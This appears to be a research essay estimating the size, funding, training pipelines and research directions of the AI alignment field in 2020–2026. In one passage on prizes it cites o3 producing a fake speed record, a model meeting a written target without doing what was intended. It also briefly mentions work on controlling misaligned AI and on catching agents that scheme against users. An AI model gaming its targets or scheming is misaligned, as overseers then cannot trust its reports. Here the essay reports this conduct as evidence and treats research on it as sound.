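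The hardest people to count are academics whose research helps with alignment although they are trying to do something else. Gavin Leech (2020), in *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large*, started from a rough figure of 84,000 to 103,000 academic computer scientists working on AI and estimated what fraction of their work was relevant:

relevant fraction = (C × CS × SL) + (S × SL)

C is the share of AI research that goes into capabilities, and S is the share that goes into short-term safety, meaning the safety of present systems. CS is the share of capabilities work that also improves short-term safety, such as making a system robust to noise. SL is the share of short-term safety work that also helps with aligning far more advanced systems. Leech assumed that a unit of this work was worth 80% less than a unit aimed directly at alignment. In the model, academia's contribution was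 still on the same order as that of the dedicated field.

The estimate is proportional to SL, the share of short-term safety work that carries over to advanced systems. Suppose that 80% of AI research is on capabilities, that 5% of this also improves short-term safety, and that another 5% of AI research is directly on short-term safety. If SL is 10%, then 0.9% of all AI research is relevant. With 90,000 academics, that is 810 people, or 162 after the discount. If SL is 1%, the discounted figure is 16. These inputs are invented for illustration. Nobody has measured the real values, and Leech had little confidence in the particular estimates.

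One commenter, Buck, gave Leech about a 30% chance of being roughly right. Buck thought alignment needed focused attention, and that people trying to do something else would rarely help with its core problems. He noted that Leech had listed nine useful academic contributions from two decades, then named two more important ones that the dedicated field had produced in a single year. Leech answered that the nine were just the ones he had happened across. Another commenter compared Leech's argument to saying that animal welfare isn't neglected because so many academics study animals.

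The comparison with animal research is good, but it has probably become less apt since 2020. Leech's argument is strongest if advanced AI resembles the systems that academics already study. The most capable systems are now language models, and university researchers can experiment on smaller models built in much the same way.

In December 2022, 80,000 Hours combined three estimates of the number of technical FTEs. A database of organisations gave a mean of 196, an adapted version of Leech's model gave 580, and McAleese's list, slightly recategorised, gave 267. The geometric mean of the three is about 310. Adding governance and advocacy brought the charity's estimate to about 400 people, with a 90% interval of 200 to 1,000. The technical figure is close to McAleese's 300, but the two are not independent because McAleese's list was one of the three inputs. The interval for Leech's method alone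 ran from 125 to 1,848, so most of the uncertainty was about academia.

Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, has since said that the number of people working on misalignment is "thousands rather than tens of thousands". In 2022 he had estimated that about 100 people worked on technical AI safety. Todd was going by his knowledge of the organisations and did not publish a list. He also said that 80,000 Hours had commissioned newer estimates from a superforecaster, which had not come out.

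### Staff at the large companies

McAleese's figures for the leading companies surprised several readers. He estimated 40 FTEs at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI, or 85 in total. He said he based these figures on the companies' research agendas and publications, and included only teams working full time on technical safety or interpretability. He conceded that this could miss large numbers of staff who work on safety some of the time. One reader thought Google DeepMind's safety team had more than 40 people.

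A much higher figure appeared in March 2026 in Parmy Olson's column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (2026). According to Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, which summarises the column, Olson counted about 373 people working full time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or about 3.4% of their combined workforce of more than 11,000. The share varied widely between companies. OpenAI reportedly had around 200 safety staff, while xAI had two or three.

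Olson's figure of 373 is more than four times McAleese's 85 for nearly the same companies, and six months of hiring is unlikely to explain the difference. For OpenAI alone, Olson gives 200 and McAleese gives 15. Olson did not disclose how she counted, and Mentat points out that "safety" could cover alignment research, attempts to break a model before release, policing users and policy work. If all 373 were technical safety researchers, replacing McAleese's 85 with them would raise his total from 604 to about 890. Some of them almost certainly are not, so 890 overcorrects for these companies, but 604 is probably too low.

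Nobody seems to have published a full count since McAleese's, and the companies have changed a lot since then. Anthropic grew from about 940 employees at the end of 2024 to 5,300 on 30 September 2026, as IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires* (2026) reports from the company's securities filing. If its alignment teams grew at the same rate, they are more than five times as large. If they grew by 21% a year, they are only 40% larger, and their share of the company has fallen by three-quarters. Outsiders cannot tell which is closer to the truth. Extending McAleese's growth rate gives about 770 FTEs for December 2026, but hiring decisions at two or three companies could easily make that estimate wrong by hundreds.

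### Papers have grown much faster than staff

One search of arXiv, where most AI researchers post their papers, used a single query with many safety-specific phrases and counted each paper only once.

| Year | Safety papers | Growth on the year before |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 351 | |
| 2022 | 427 | 22% |
| 2023 | 890 | 108% |
| 2024 | 2,191 | 146% |
| 2025 | 3,813 | 74% |

The average growth is about 81% a year, nearly four times McAleese's rate for staff. He had not expected this. In 2022 he predicted that papers would increase at the same rate as researchers, using Lotka's law, an old rule about how unevenly researchers publish. It gives the number of people who have published X papers as

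Y = C / Xⁿ

where C is the number who have published exactly one, and n describes how quickly the numbers fall off. On the Alignment Forum, McAleese found that n was about 2.3. With 80 people who had posted once, the rule gives about 16 who had posted twice and 6 who had posted three times. Multiplying each group by its number of posts and adding up gives the total output. Since C appears in every term, doubling C doubles the total.

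The calculation is correct, but the conclusion is already in the assumptions. It holds only if newcomers publish in the same pattern as existing researchers and the headcount includes everyone who writes the papers. The second condition clearly failed. There were about 1.4 safety papers for each researcher in McAleese's count in 2022, and 6.3 in 2025. It is far more likely that thousands of the papers had authors McAleese did not count than that the same kind of researcher became more than four times as productive in three years.

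The timing suggests that many of the new authors were machine-learning researchers from outside safety organisations. In 2022 the number of papers grew at about the same rate as staff. Then ChatGPT came out, and the number of papers more than doubled in each of the next two years. Machine-learning researchers suddenly had language models to study, with obvious faults such as obeying harmful requests if a user phrased them cleverly. A doctoral student who writes one paper on this and then moves on adds to the number of safety papers without joining a safety organisation.

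Some of the growth is only a change of vocabulary. The search finds phrases in titles and abstracts, so it misses work from before a phrase became common and picks up recent work that adopted a fashionable term. The annual number of machine learning papers has also been roughly doubling every two years (41% growth a year). AI help with writing and coding must account for some of the increase as well, but probably not the largest part, because the steepest rise was in 2024 and growth slowed in 2025, when the tools were better and more people used them.

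Neither series is a good measure of how much alignment research people do. McAleese's count leaves out people who do a great deal of it, while the paper count includes work that many alignment researchers would not consider alignment research. Effort has probably grown by between 21% and 81% a year since 2021. Over four years, the lower rate would roughly double the field, and the higher rate would make it about eleven times as large.

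### The ratio to capabilities researchers

In 2022 Todd compared about 100 safety researchers with more than 100,000 people working on capabilities, a ratio of 1,000 to 1. The following year a ratio of 300 to 1 became popular. It divided the same 100,000 by McAleese's figure of 300 safety researchers, so the apparent improvement came entirely from a more generous count of safety researchers. The 100,000 was a guess based partly on the 30,000 people who had attended a single machine-learning conference.

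The 100,000 figure is also doubtful. McAleese thought the number of capabilities researchers was far lower, because he would count only people who advance the state of the art. Ngo similarly argued that most machine-learning research is neither alignment nor capabilities research. By McAleese's definition, the ratio might be tens to one rather than hundreds to one, though he did not calculate it.

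No good current figure exists. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, estimated that the United States had about 519,000 AI development workers in March 2026. CSET trained a classifier to recognise jobs that contribute directly to building AI systems, leaving out people who only use AI at work. Dividing 519,000 by 604 gives about 860 to 1, but this ratio means very little because CSET's figure includes everyone who fine-tunes or deploys a model for a bank or a hospital, and it covers only the United States, while McAleese's covers the world.

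The companies that build the most capable systems offer a better comparison. Olson's count implies about 28 other employees for each person working on safety. Many of these employees work in sales, finance or recruitment, so the ratio of capabilities researchers to safety staff must be lower. Financial Express' *From AI agents to IPO ambitions* reports that technical employees make up 56% of Anthropic's workforce. If the same were true at all four companies, they would have about 6,200 technical employees. Even if all 373 safety staff were among them, there would be about 16 other technical employees for each safety employee. A stricter definition of alignment research would raise the ratio, perhaps by a lot.

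One reader showed how small the field is by comparing it with work on climate change, such as the roughly 690,000 green jobs in the UK. McAleese replied that a fair comparison was hard to choose, and listed some large technical projects that seemed closer to AI safety. About 2,000 researchers worked on the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine, around 3,000 on the Human Genome Project and a similar number on site at CERN, the particle physics laboratory. He concluded that a few thousand talented and focused people could make progress on a major technical problem. The figures are rough because they came from ChatGPT with web search. The examples are mostly successes, and their leaders knew fairly well what they were trying to make. A reader answered that even if a few thousand people might be enough, too few would be much worse than too many.

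Whether alignment is catching up with capabilities depends on whether one counts people or papers. A reader of McAleese's analysis estimated that the capabilities field was growing by 30% to 40% a year, partly because OpenAI had grown from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000 in 2025. If technical safety grows by 21% a year, the ratio of capabilities workers to safety workers doubles every five to ten years. But safety papers have been increasing about twice as fast as machine-learning papers in general, so by that measure safety is gaining ground. Both trends can be real because many of the new safety papers probably come from people whom the popular ratios count among the 100,000 machine-learning researchers, not among the safety researchers.

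## What limits turning money and applicants into researchers

Money for AI safety has grown much faster than the number of people doing the research. Coefficient Giving, the field's largest funder, committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (recruiting and training people) in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. It expects to pass $1 billion in 2026, according to Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. Funding would then have risen sixfold in two years, while staff would have grown by less than 50% at McAleese's rate of 21% a year. Some of the extra money buys computing power and higher salaries, but people in the field mostly attribute this gap to shortages at later stages between the donor and the working researcher.

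### What donors have pledged and what they have paid

Most of the sums in the headlines are pledges, and most of that money may never go to AI safety.

| Donor | Pledge or endowment | Commitments so far | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | – | Over $1bn expected in 2026 | Technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding |
| OpenAI Foundation | $25bn, no deadline | $1bn in eight months, several hundred million of it paid | Health, AI resilience, jobs, communities |
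| Anthropic's founders | $112bn at the November offer price | Recipients undecided | Charity in general |
| Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | About $80bn in shares | $200m | Making AI more beneficial |

Even Coefficient's figure counts money promised to grantees rather than money spent in the year. It includes more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems that may be misaligned, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress. Coefficient also funds other causes. According to TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*, its chief executive, Alexander Berger, put its total giving for 2026 at $2 billion, about half of it for global health charities.

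The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, is far richer but has given much less to alignment. Its stake in the company was worth $167 billion at the end of 2025, more than the assets of any other American charity, yet it gave away only about $41 million that year, according to the tax filing quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). WTOP's *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026) notes that the foundation pledged $25 billion in October 2025 without giving a time frame. In March 2026 it promised at least $1 billion within the year. TMTPost's *OpenAI非营利基金会资产达1670亿美元，成为美国资产规模最大的慈善机构* reports that by December the foundation had approved that much and paid out several hundred million.

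Alignment gets only part of the OpenAI Foundation's money. AI resilience is one of its three programmes, and the foundation's *Resilience in the age of AI* lists four areas within it: engineered pandemics, cyberattacks, the effects of AI on young people, and the safety of AI models. Another $50 million went to 163 community nonprofits, including arts groups and local newspapers, according to the foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026). One rough estimate is that $250 million of the foundation's 2026 giving will go to AI safety.

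Anthropic's seven founders have promised to give away 80% of their shares. They hold about 1.69 billion shares, so the pledge is worth $112 billion at the November offer price of $83. The company describes the pledges in its filing as voluntary and revocable, and the founders have not decided when or to whom they will give, according to World Journal's *Anthropic上市 7名創辦人80%股權捐做慈善*.

The share sale in November raised $81 billion, but nearly all of it went to Anthropic. Existing shareholders sold 23.65 million of the 980 million shares for about $2 billion, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday*. Employees could also sell 10% of their shares on the first day of trading. The prospectus allowed insiders other than the founders to sell up to 316 million shares that day, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry*. Selling all of them at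 the offer price would have brought in $26 billion, but nobody knows how much money from these sales will reach charities. Many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*.

Employees have made pledges too. TechCrunch estimated these at $23 billion, with another $53 billion from Anthropic, which matches some gifts three to one (UA.News' *Anthropic IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity*). Some of the shares may go into donor-advised funds, where donors give the money away at once but can take years to recommend recipients. TechCrunch's interviews suggest that much of the money will go to AI safety and to groups in effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways to do good by giving. By contrast, the first commitment from the Public Benefit Fund,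 which holds 5% of Anthropic's shares, was $200 million to study how AI affects workers.

The main philanthropic funders' expected giving to AI safety adds up to about $1.8 billion for 2026, compared with about $550 million for 2025. Both totals include guesses and count some money twice, and more than half of each comes from Coefficient. Even so, the field's funding has probably tripled in a year, and the founders of Anthropic have not yet given it much of their new wealth.

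### Too few people to give the money away

A grantmaker has to find projects, judge their quality and check that the people proposing them can carry them out. In early 2026 Julian Hazell, a former Coefficient grantmaker, estimated that only 30 to 60 people worldwide did this for AI safety. The number has probably risen since, because the main funders now have about 110 staff working on AI safety, though not all of them assess grants.

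The best evidence that grantmakers were scarce is what happened when Coefficient hired more of them. Its technical AI safety team tripled within a year, and the team's grants rose from $40 million in 2024 to more than $140 million in 2025. Hazell said the good done per dollar stayed about the same. If the team had been running out of good projects, the new staff would have had to fund worse ones. However, the grantmakers judged the quality of their own grants, before most of the research could have shown results.

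Excellent projects may also be scarce. Peter Favaloro, who made technical safety grants at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient), agreed that a lack of staff had limited its grantmaking. But when the team looked for missed opportunities, it was surprised by how few excellent projects were ready to fund. More grantmakers would not have solved that unless some of them helped create projects.

Coefficient Giving now does more of this and decides faster. A typical grant needs active approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. Tsimerman's mathematical institute got its first $10 million 12 days after the first conversation. Coefficient has also approved $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation under Geoffrey Irving. A grant of that size takes far less of a grantmaker's time than 160 grants of $1 million, but it relies heavily on one judgment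 about one team. Coefficient still says staff time is the main limit on its impact.

Funders could use prizes to spend money with fewer grantmakers, because they would only have to judge the results. The usual example is the $10 million Ansari XPRIZE for private spaceflight, which 26 teams spent more than $100 million trying to win. But alignment has few targets as easy to check as whether a spacecraft has reached space, and o3's fake speed record shows how easily a system can meet a written target without doing what the people who set it wanted. Small bounties for checkable tasks, such as reproducing a paper's main result, look more promising than one big prize for alignment.

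### Founders and managers

In September 2026 Coefficient Giving launched Project Tailwind, a call for people to found AI safety organisations. Someone with only an idea can get between $200,000 and $2 million to spend 9 to 18 months testing it and building a team. Grants at the next stage are $2 million to $20 million over 18 to 36 months, and the largest grants can exceed $200 million. Founders can apply for the next stage as soon as the work is going well, and Coefficient encourages them to pay salaries high enough to compete for the best people.

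Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind* states that "top talent is the bottleneck to progress". Funders often say this, but Coefficient Giving is also paying talent scouts and offering a bounty for referring a successful founder, which it would probably not do if it already had more good founders than it could fund. Writing from the donor's side, Astral Codex Ten similarly told readers that billionaires already had most of the obvious causes covered, except for some partisan groups and political candidates, who cannot take certain kinds of institutional money.

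Still, nobody has good data on whether the field lacks founders. A review of the field's hiring needs in spring 2026 found mostly anecdotes and could only offer a guess that people start a few dozen AI safety organisations a year at most. One plausible problem is that funders want evidence of a founder's credibility, which people usually earn through research fellowships. Funders may therefore back good researchers who manage poorly and never consider good managers who have no research record.

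Organisations also struggle to hire operations staff, who run the finances, recruitment, contracts and programmes. They can find an accountant or a lawyer outside the field, but whoever runs a research programme needs to know the field well. The review found that candidates tended to have either experience or a strong commitment to AI safety, but not both. Senior people, such as heads of operations, were particularly scarce. One such hire might let an organisation hire several more researchers, so a lack of managers can be mistaken for a lack of research jobs.

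### Training more people than the field can count

Most newcomers to technical research come through fellowships, which last from a few weeks to several months and usually pair each person with an experienced researcher. MATS is probably the best known. The spring review found that many fellowships accepted fewer than 3% of applicants. The share of people who get into at least one fellowship can be higher, because the same person can apply to many. Someone with an independent 3% chance at each of five fellowships would have a 14% chance of getting into at least one.

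Even so, the programmes must be turning away some good people. Several receive thousands of applications for each intake, so reviewers can spend only a short time on each one, and even the best assessment methods predict job performance only moderately well. Yet many fellowships take fewer people than they have room for, either because they set the bar too high or because they run out of suitable applicants. A low acceptance rate is consistent with both explanations. Following some of the rejected applicants for a year or two would help to show which is right.

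The review forecast that 2,000 to 2,500 people would finish these fellowships in 2026, three to four times the 604 full-time researchers McAleese counted in 2025. MATS reports that about 80% of its alumni from before 2025 work on AI safety, and a separate summary of several programmes found a similar figure. If 80% of the 2026 fellows also stayed, the field would gain 1,600 to 2,000 people in a year. At McAleese's growth rate, it gains about 130 a year. If a fifth of existing researchers also left each year and were replaced, that would add about 120 openings, for a total of about 250.

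These figures can't all describe the same thing. Some fellows attend more than one programme and get counted each time, and others go into policy. Some take jobs at universities, companies or government bodies that McAleese's count misses. But the count would have to miss well over a thousand new researchers every year to explain the gap, which seems unlikely. Probably either the 80% figure is too high for most fellowships, or "staying in the field" includes many people who are studying, working part time or doing another fellowship.

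There is good reason to doubt that the 80% figure applies to everyone. MATS is prestigious and selective, so its alumni should find jobs more easily than people who took a short online course. They also entered the job market when fewer fellows were competing for each place. Alumni who left the field may be harder to trace, which would inflate the figure. And a programme that selects committed people will have high retention even if it doesn't affect their career choices. Suppose 80 of 100 alumni now work on AI safety, but 60 of them would have done so without the fellowship. The programme has then added 20 people to the field, which is a good result but only a quarter of the number who work in it.

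Fellows can do useful research before they have a permanent job. If the average fellowship amounted to three months of full-time work, 2,250 fellows would do about 560 years of work, nearly as much as the whole field does in a year by McAleese's estimate. That might be another reason safety papers have increased so much faster than staff, and it means beginners could be doing a large share of the field's research.

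### Mentors and jobs

Beginners need supervision from experienced researchers, and training those researchers is harder than creating fellowships. If each mentor took four fellows at a time, twice a year, 2,250 fellows would need about 280 mentors. That is nearly half the number of researchers McAleese counted, and many of those researchers are too junior or too busy with their own work to supervise anyone.

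John Teichman of MATS interviewed hiring managers and concluded that the shortage of senior staff also makes jobs harder to get. Organisations without enough senior staff cannot supervise beginners, so they hire only people who can work independently from the start. Newcomers therefore need experience to get the jobs that would provide it. The spring review suggests that advances in AI are making this worse by shifting demand towards more senior staff. If so, more fellowships of the same kind will mostly increase the number of people waiting for jobs.

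Research managers partly ease this limit by helping researchers plan and finish their work, and they need not be outstanding researchers themselves. The review found them especially scarce. Each one can make several other people more productive, but fellowships train very few of them because they mostly select for research ability.

The same mismatch explains why organisations complain of a talent shortage while hundreds of people apply for a single job. Many openings for generalists attract plenty of applicants but almost nobody the employer wants. The mismatch extends to information security, which few programmes in the field teach even though nearly half of the AI company jobs on 80,000 Hours' job board called for it.

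Much of this evidence comes from organisations with an interest in the answer. The review relied heavily on posts by staff at Coefficient and MATS, and MATS, as a training programme, has reasons to think the field needs more training. Its report of a shortage of senior researchers is more convincing, because its business is producing junior ones.

Organizations with money can raise salaries and recruit experienced researchers from elsewhere faster than the field can train new ones. How much this helps depends on where the researchers come from. An alignment researcher who leaves Anthropic to join a nonprofit may gain independence, but the number of alignment researchers stays the same. If a capabilities researcher makes the same move, alignment gains a skilled person and capabilities research loses one. Tsimerman's institute draws on mathematicians from outside AI, who are experienced researchers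 but will need time to learn which problems matter.

### Donors who own the companies

Much of the new money comes from people whose wealth depends on the companies that safety researchers study. Critics in Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* predict that these donors will favour work that makes AI companies look responsible without getting in their way. That would benefit evaluations, alignment research and moderate policy proposals, but probably not the Machine Intelligence Research Institute or PauseAI, which campaigns to halt the development of more powerful AI. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy who now works at Anthropic, has argued for safety measures that companies can adopt without slowing down. Critics see this as reasoning to be expected from people with a stake in the company.

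On this account, the bias would bring technical alignment more money. But it would hurt advocacy, and alignment research whose results might show that a company should stop. The bias would be hard to detect because no donor has to reject an awkward proposal openly. Grantmakers can find other proposals more exciting, and researchers can learn not to write the awkward ones.

Leif Wenar, a Stanford philosopher who has harshly criticised effective altruism, would welcome Anthropic employees spending money on improving their own industry because they know it best. But he warned that people paid by those they hold to account will struggle to resist commercial pressure unless the whole industry faces the same scrutiny. New donors could also make the field less dependent on Coefficient, which Benjamin Todd estimated in early 2025 was directing more than half of philanthropic AI safety funding. Some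 groups got about 80% of their budgets from it. When its main donor stopped funding certain kinds of work, few others could step in. Coefficient has asked for more funders to correct its blind spots. But a hundred donors who work at the same company and read the same recommendations may add less variety than a hundred unconnected donors would.

METR protects its independence by refusing donations from AI companies and their executives, and told Transformer that in practice it has usually been stricter than its policy requires. Epoch AI does take money from large AI companies, and several other groups, including the Center for AI Safety, have no published policy on gifts from those companies' employees. Refusing such money means that the groups best placed to check AI companies can't use much of the largest new source of funding. They will need donors like Coefficient, whose money comes mostly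 from Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna's Facebook fortune. Even Moskovitz and Tuna held a stake in Anthropic, which they moved into a nonprofit in 2025 to avoid profiting from it personally, according to KSL.

The money also rises and falls with the value of AI companies. In February 2026, when investors valued Anthropic at $380 billion, the founders' pledges were worth about $38 billion. By November they were worth $112 billion, although the founders had not promised a larger share. A fall in the share price could undo this just as quickly. TNW argues that the budget for checking AI would then shrink just as the case for checking it grew stronger. Whether the case grew stronger would depend on why the price fell. Alignment research might be less urgent if AI progress had stalled, but it would be more urgent if a serious accident had frightened investors.

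When the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in 2022, its charitable arm, the Future Fund, could not pay grants it had promised. Some people had already left their jobs to start AI safety projects. Anthropic, by contrast, has a real product and revenue, and donors who earned their shares legitimately should not have their gifts clawed back as some of FTX's were. But an organisation that hires 30 researchers expecting a gift can still run out of money if the gift never comes. Multi-year grants are safer. Coefficient's three-year grant to Epoch AI, for example, should still be paying salaries in 2028, whatever happens to Anthropic's shares.

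## Which research directions received the new people and money

Since about 2020, alignment research has moved from theory towards experiments on real AI models. Much of this shift happened before the public paid much attention to AI risk, so public attention cannot have started it. In 2026 a few large grants began funding theory again.

A field can grow without changing the share of researchers in each direction. Suppose 100 people work on alignment, with 50 in interpretability, 30 in evaluations and 20 in agent foundations. If every direction doubles, the numbers become 100, 60 and 40, and agent foundations still has 20% of the field. If all 100 newcomers go into evaluations instead, evaluations grows to 130 people, and agent foundations still has 20 people but only 10% of the field.

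The cause of a change in shares is also hard to identify. ChatGPT's release at the end of November 2022 both drew public attention and gave researchers more to study, so someone who took up experimental work in 2023 might have been responding to either. Shifts already under way by 2022 are more informative, because the surge in attention came too late to explain them.

### From philosophy to experiments

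The broadest record is a July 2026 dataset of 323 events between 2005 and June 2026, including the founding of organisations, notable papers, grants and new laws. It covers 129 actors and 18 directions. The group of directions called "foundations and strategy" includes agent foundations, forecasting, philosophical work on global risks and research on how machines could learn human values. This group's share of events fell from 67% before 2014 to 6% in 2024–2026, while the share for technical work on AI models rose to about 60%, with governance making up most of the rest.

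Both percentages represent only a few events. The 67% before 2014 is six of nine events, and the 6% from 2024 onwards is about five of 82, not counting grants. The number of foundations and strategy events therefore stayed about the same while everything else grew, much as happened with agent foundations in the second example.

Every event before 2013 is the founding of an organisation, compared with about 28% of events since 2024. The compiler also searched recent years far more thoroughly, using original documents instead of later histories. A theory paper from 2010 was therefore less likely to be included than an experiment from 2025, so the exact shares deserve little weight.

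The direction of the change is much harder to doubt, because the main institutions that did the older work closed or changed their purpose. Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, where Bostrom worked, closed in April 2024. The same year, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which had done the most to develop agent foundations, shifted from research to communications and policy.

The pattern is different when measured by number of papers. The compiler also searched arXiv for individual research directions, and the results of two of those searches can be compared with the total for all safety papers.

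| Year | Interpretability | RLHF and related methods | All safety papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 69 | 25 | 351 |
| 2022 | 81 | 43 | 427 |
| 2023 | 125 | 275 | 890 |
| 2024 | 257 | 1,010 | 2,191 |
| 2025 | 657 | 1,777 | 3,813 |

Measured by number of papers, interpretability grew roughly in line with the safety field as a whole. Between 2021 and 2025, interpretability papers increased almost tenfold and safety papers elevenfold. The number of interpretability papers was equal to 20% of the number of safety papers in 2021, 12% in 2024 and 17% in 2025. These percentages are rough because the two counts come from separate searches, and some interpretability papers will not have matched the search for safety papers.

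RLHF papers increased 71-fold, but counting them all as alignment research would overstate the field's growth. RLHF is an alignment method that has mostly become ordinary engineering. It is now a standard way to train commercial language models, and many people who write about it just want a better product.

### Where the grants went

The dataset has 79 itemized grants worth $764 million, so a few large ones can change the totals. Open Philanthropy's spending on technical safety rose from $6.6 million in 2016 to $43.2 million in 2017, for example, but $30 million of the 2017 figure was a single grant to OpenAI.

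Governments began spending heavily in 2023. They account for about $339 million of the $764 million, compared with $415 million from philanthropists over the whole period. But some of the government figures are announced budgets. Canada's C$50 million, for instance, is spread over five years, and a later government could cut it.

The largest funding category is fieldbuilding, at $326 million, which includes fellowships and much of the funding for the UK's AI Security Institute. Fellows and institute staff work on many things, so more than 40% of the total funding is hard to assign to a research direction.

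Funding for evaluations grew the most in the dataset, from no itemized grants before 2024 to about $97 million since. However, about $76 million of this went to government bodies in Canada, Australia, the European Union and the United States, and the compiler counted all of it as evaluations funding even though such bodies also do other things. Another $9 million came from a fund run by the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies. Not all of that fund's projects are relevant to alignment. The forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists an Apollo Research project to catch AI agents that scheme against their users, but also a Caltech project to detect biological threats made of disguised proteins.

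Evaluation work has grown. About a sixth of the researchers in McAleese's 2025 count were at organisations that mainly do evaluations, and one such organisation, METR, started only in 2022.

The dataset's compiler claims that interpretability is severely underfunded. It has only $1.04 million in itemized grants, and the compiler calculates that it produces 37 times as many papers as expected from that amount. The expected number is interpretability's grant total multiplied by the average number of papers per grant dollar across all directions. This comparison would be sensible if every direction relied on grants to the same extent.

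Anthropic and Google DeepMind pay for interpretability teams out of their own budgets. Investors also put $50 million into Goodfire, an interpretability company, which the dataset counts separately because investors expect a return. That one investment is almost 50 times the itemized interpretability grants, which total about $1 million. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* describes tens of millions of dollars going into the field, which is a much more plausible total. The figure of 37 mostly reflects whose spending is public, but it does suggest that companies have unusual influence over which interpretability research gets done.

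### What companies and mentors choose

Google DeepMind's interpretability team changed its approach in 2025. It had been trying to reverse-engineer models, working out their internal computations in as much detail as possible. Smith and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that the team now picks problems that bear directly on making advanced AI go well and that it is best placed to solve, and checks its progress by experiment. This was a large change for the people involved, but a count of researchers by direction would not show it, because they all still work on interpretability.

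In July 2023, OpenAI set up the Superalignment team under Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike to find ways of supervising AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over four years. In May 2024, both leaders left and OpenAI disbanded the team. Leike said on leaving that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power.

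If OpenAI had kept its promise of computing power, this might have been the largest shift of resources towards alignment that any company had made. Outsiders could not check how much the team received, so a record of announcements would overstate what happened. Scalable oversight lost its largest backer because OpenAI decided to end the team. Fading public concern cannot explain that decision, since concern was still near its 2023 level, and neither can a lack of models to study. The research continued elsewhere, as Leike joined Anthropic and other groups took up similar problems.

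Companies also influence what newcomers learn to do. OpenAI's fellowship for outside researchers prioritises areas such as evaluations, robustness and the oversight of AI agents, and prefers empirical work, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI opens applications for an external AI safety research fellowship* (2026). The fellowship lasts less than five months, and fellows are expected to produce something substantial, such as a paper, benchmark or dataset. Business Today's *Anthropic AI Safety Fellowship 2026* describes a similar four-month programme, whose safety fellows work on scalable oversight, robustness, mechanistic interpretability and AI welfare. More than 80% of its earlier fellows produced a paper or another public result.

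These deadlines matter as much as the lists of topics. In four months, a fellow can test a new way to monitor agents but would struggle to develop a new theory of agency. Fellows also need models to experiment on. OpenAI gives its fellows credits to use its models but no access to its internal systems, while Anthropic's fellows mostly use open models and public interfaces. Such programmes would have been difficult to run before capable models were available outside the companies that made them.

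Most fellowships leave the choice of topics largely to mentors. For *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships*, published in December 2026, Pranjal Garg, who has applied to many such programmes, collected projects and mentor streams from four fellowships (MATS, SPAR, Pivotal and AI Safety Camp) and labelled each with its research themes. Garg treats each project as a senior researcher's bet on what the next generation should learn.

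Project lists are useful for studying allocation because they show the choice of direction a year or more before any papers appear. But they are better evidence of what mentors want than of what fellows end up doing, since they don't show how many fellows joined each project or what they did on it. At MATS, for example, fellows and mentors develop the research directions together, according to MATS's *Summer 2026*.

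Some directions are also easier to enter than others. *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment and safety* (2023) suggested, with low confidence, that mechanistic interpretability probably already had its share of people. One attraction was that newcomers could find many projects already broken into manageable pieces. If that is why people chose it, they would keep arriving whether or not the research was going well. The paper counts fit this. Astral Codex Ten says researchers were confused and miserable about interpretability again by 2024–2025, yet the number of papers more than doubled in 2025. Papers come out some time after researchers choose a topic, though, so some of these researchers must have started while hopes were still high.

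### Money for work that others neglect

Several funders have looked for research that companies and fellowships tend to pass over. The UK's AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with more than £15 million from governments, charities and companies. By February 2026 the programme had £27 million and had chosen its first 60 projects. The institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* says they come from fields including mathematics, economics, learning theory and cognitive science.

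In one project, the economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT will apply the economics of rules and incentives to AI systems. They will study what happens when developers can deliberately make a system forget things, which employers cannot do with people. In another project, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford will study the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts a model during training. With present optimisers, it is hard to predict which of many possible solutions training will produce. Silverstein and Ganguli will test an optimiser whose behaviour follows a known probability distribution. They hope this would let developers steer training away from misaligned solutions.

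The usual route through a fellowship would probably never have reached these people. But not every grantee was an outsider. LawZero, a nonprofit founded by Yoshua Bengio, won funding for an AI system designed to judge how reliable information is without pursuing goals of its own. *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*, a release from the UK's science and technology department (DSIT), lists Bengio on the Alignment Project's advisory board.

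More than 800 applications came from 466 institutions in 42 countries. Reviewers shortlisted 101 and funded 60 of them, perhaps because the project had enough money for nearly all the good proposals, or because reviewers shortlisted only about as many as they could afford. Either way, hundreds of groups were willing to work on alignment if somebody paid them, although they might have proposed work they were already doing. The grants would average at most £450,000, even if the project spent the whole £27 million on this first round.

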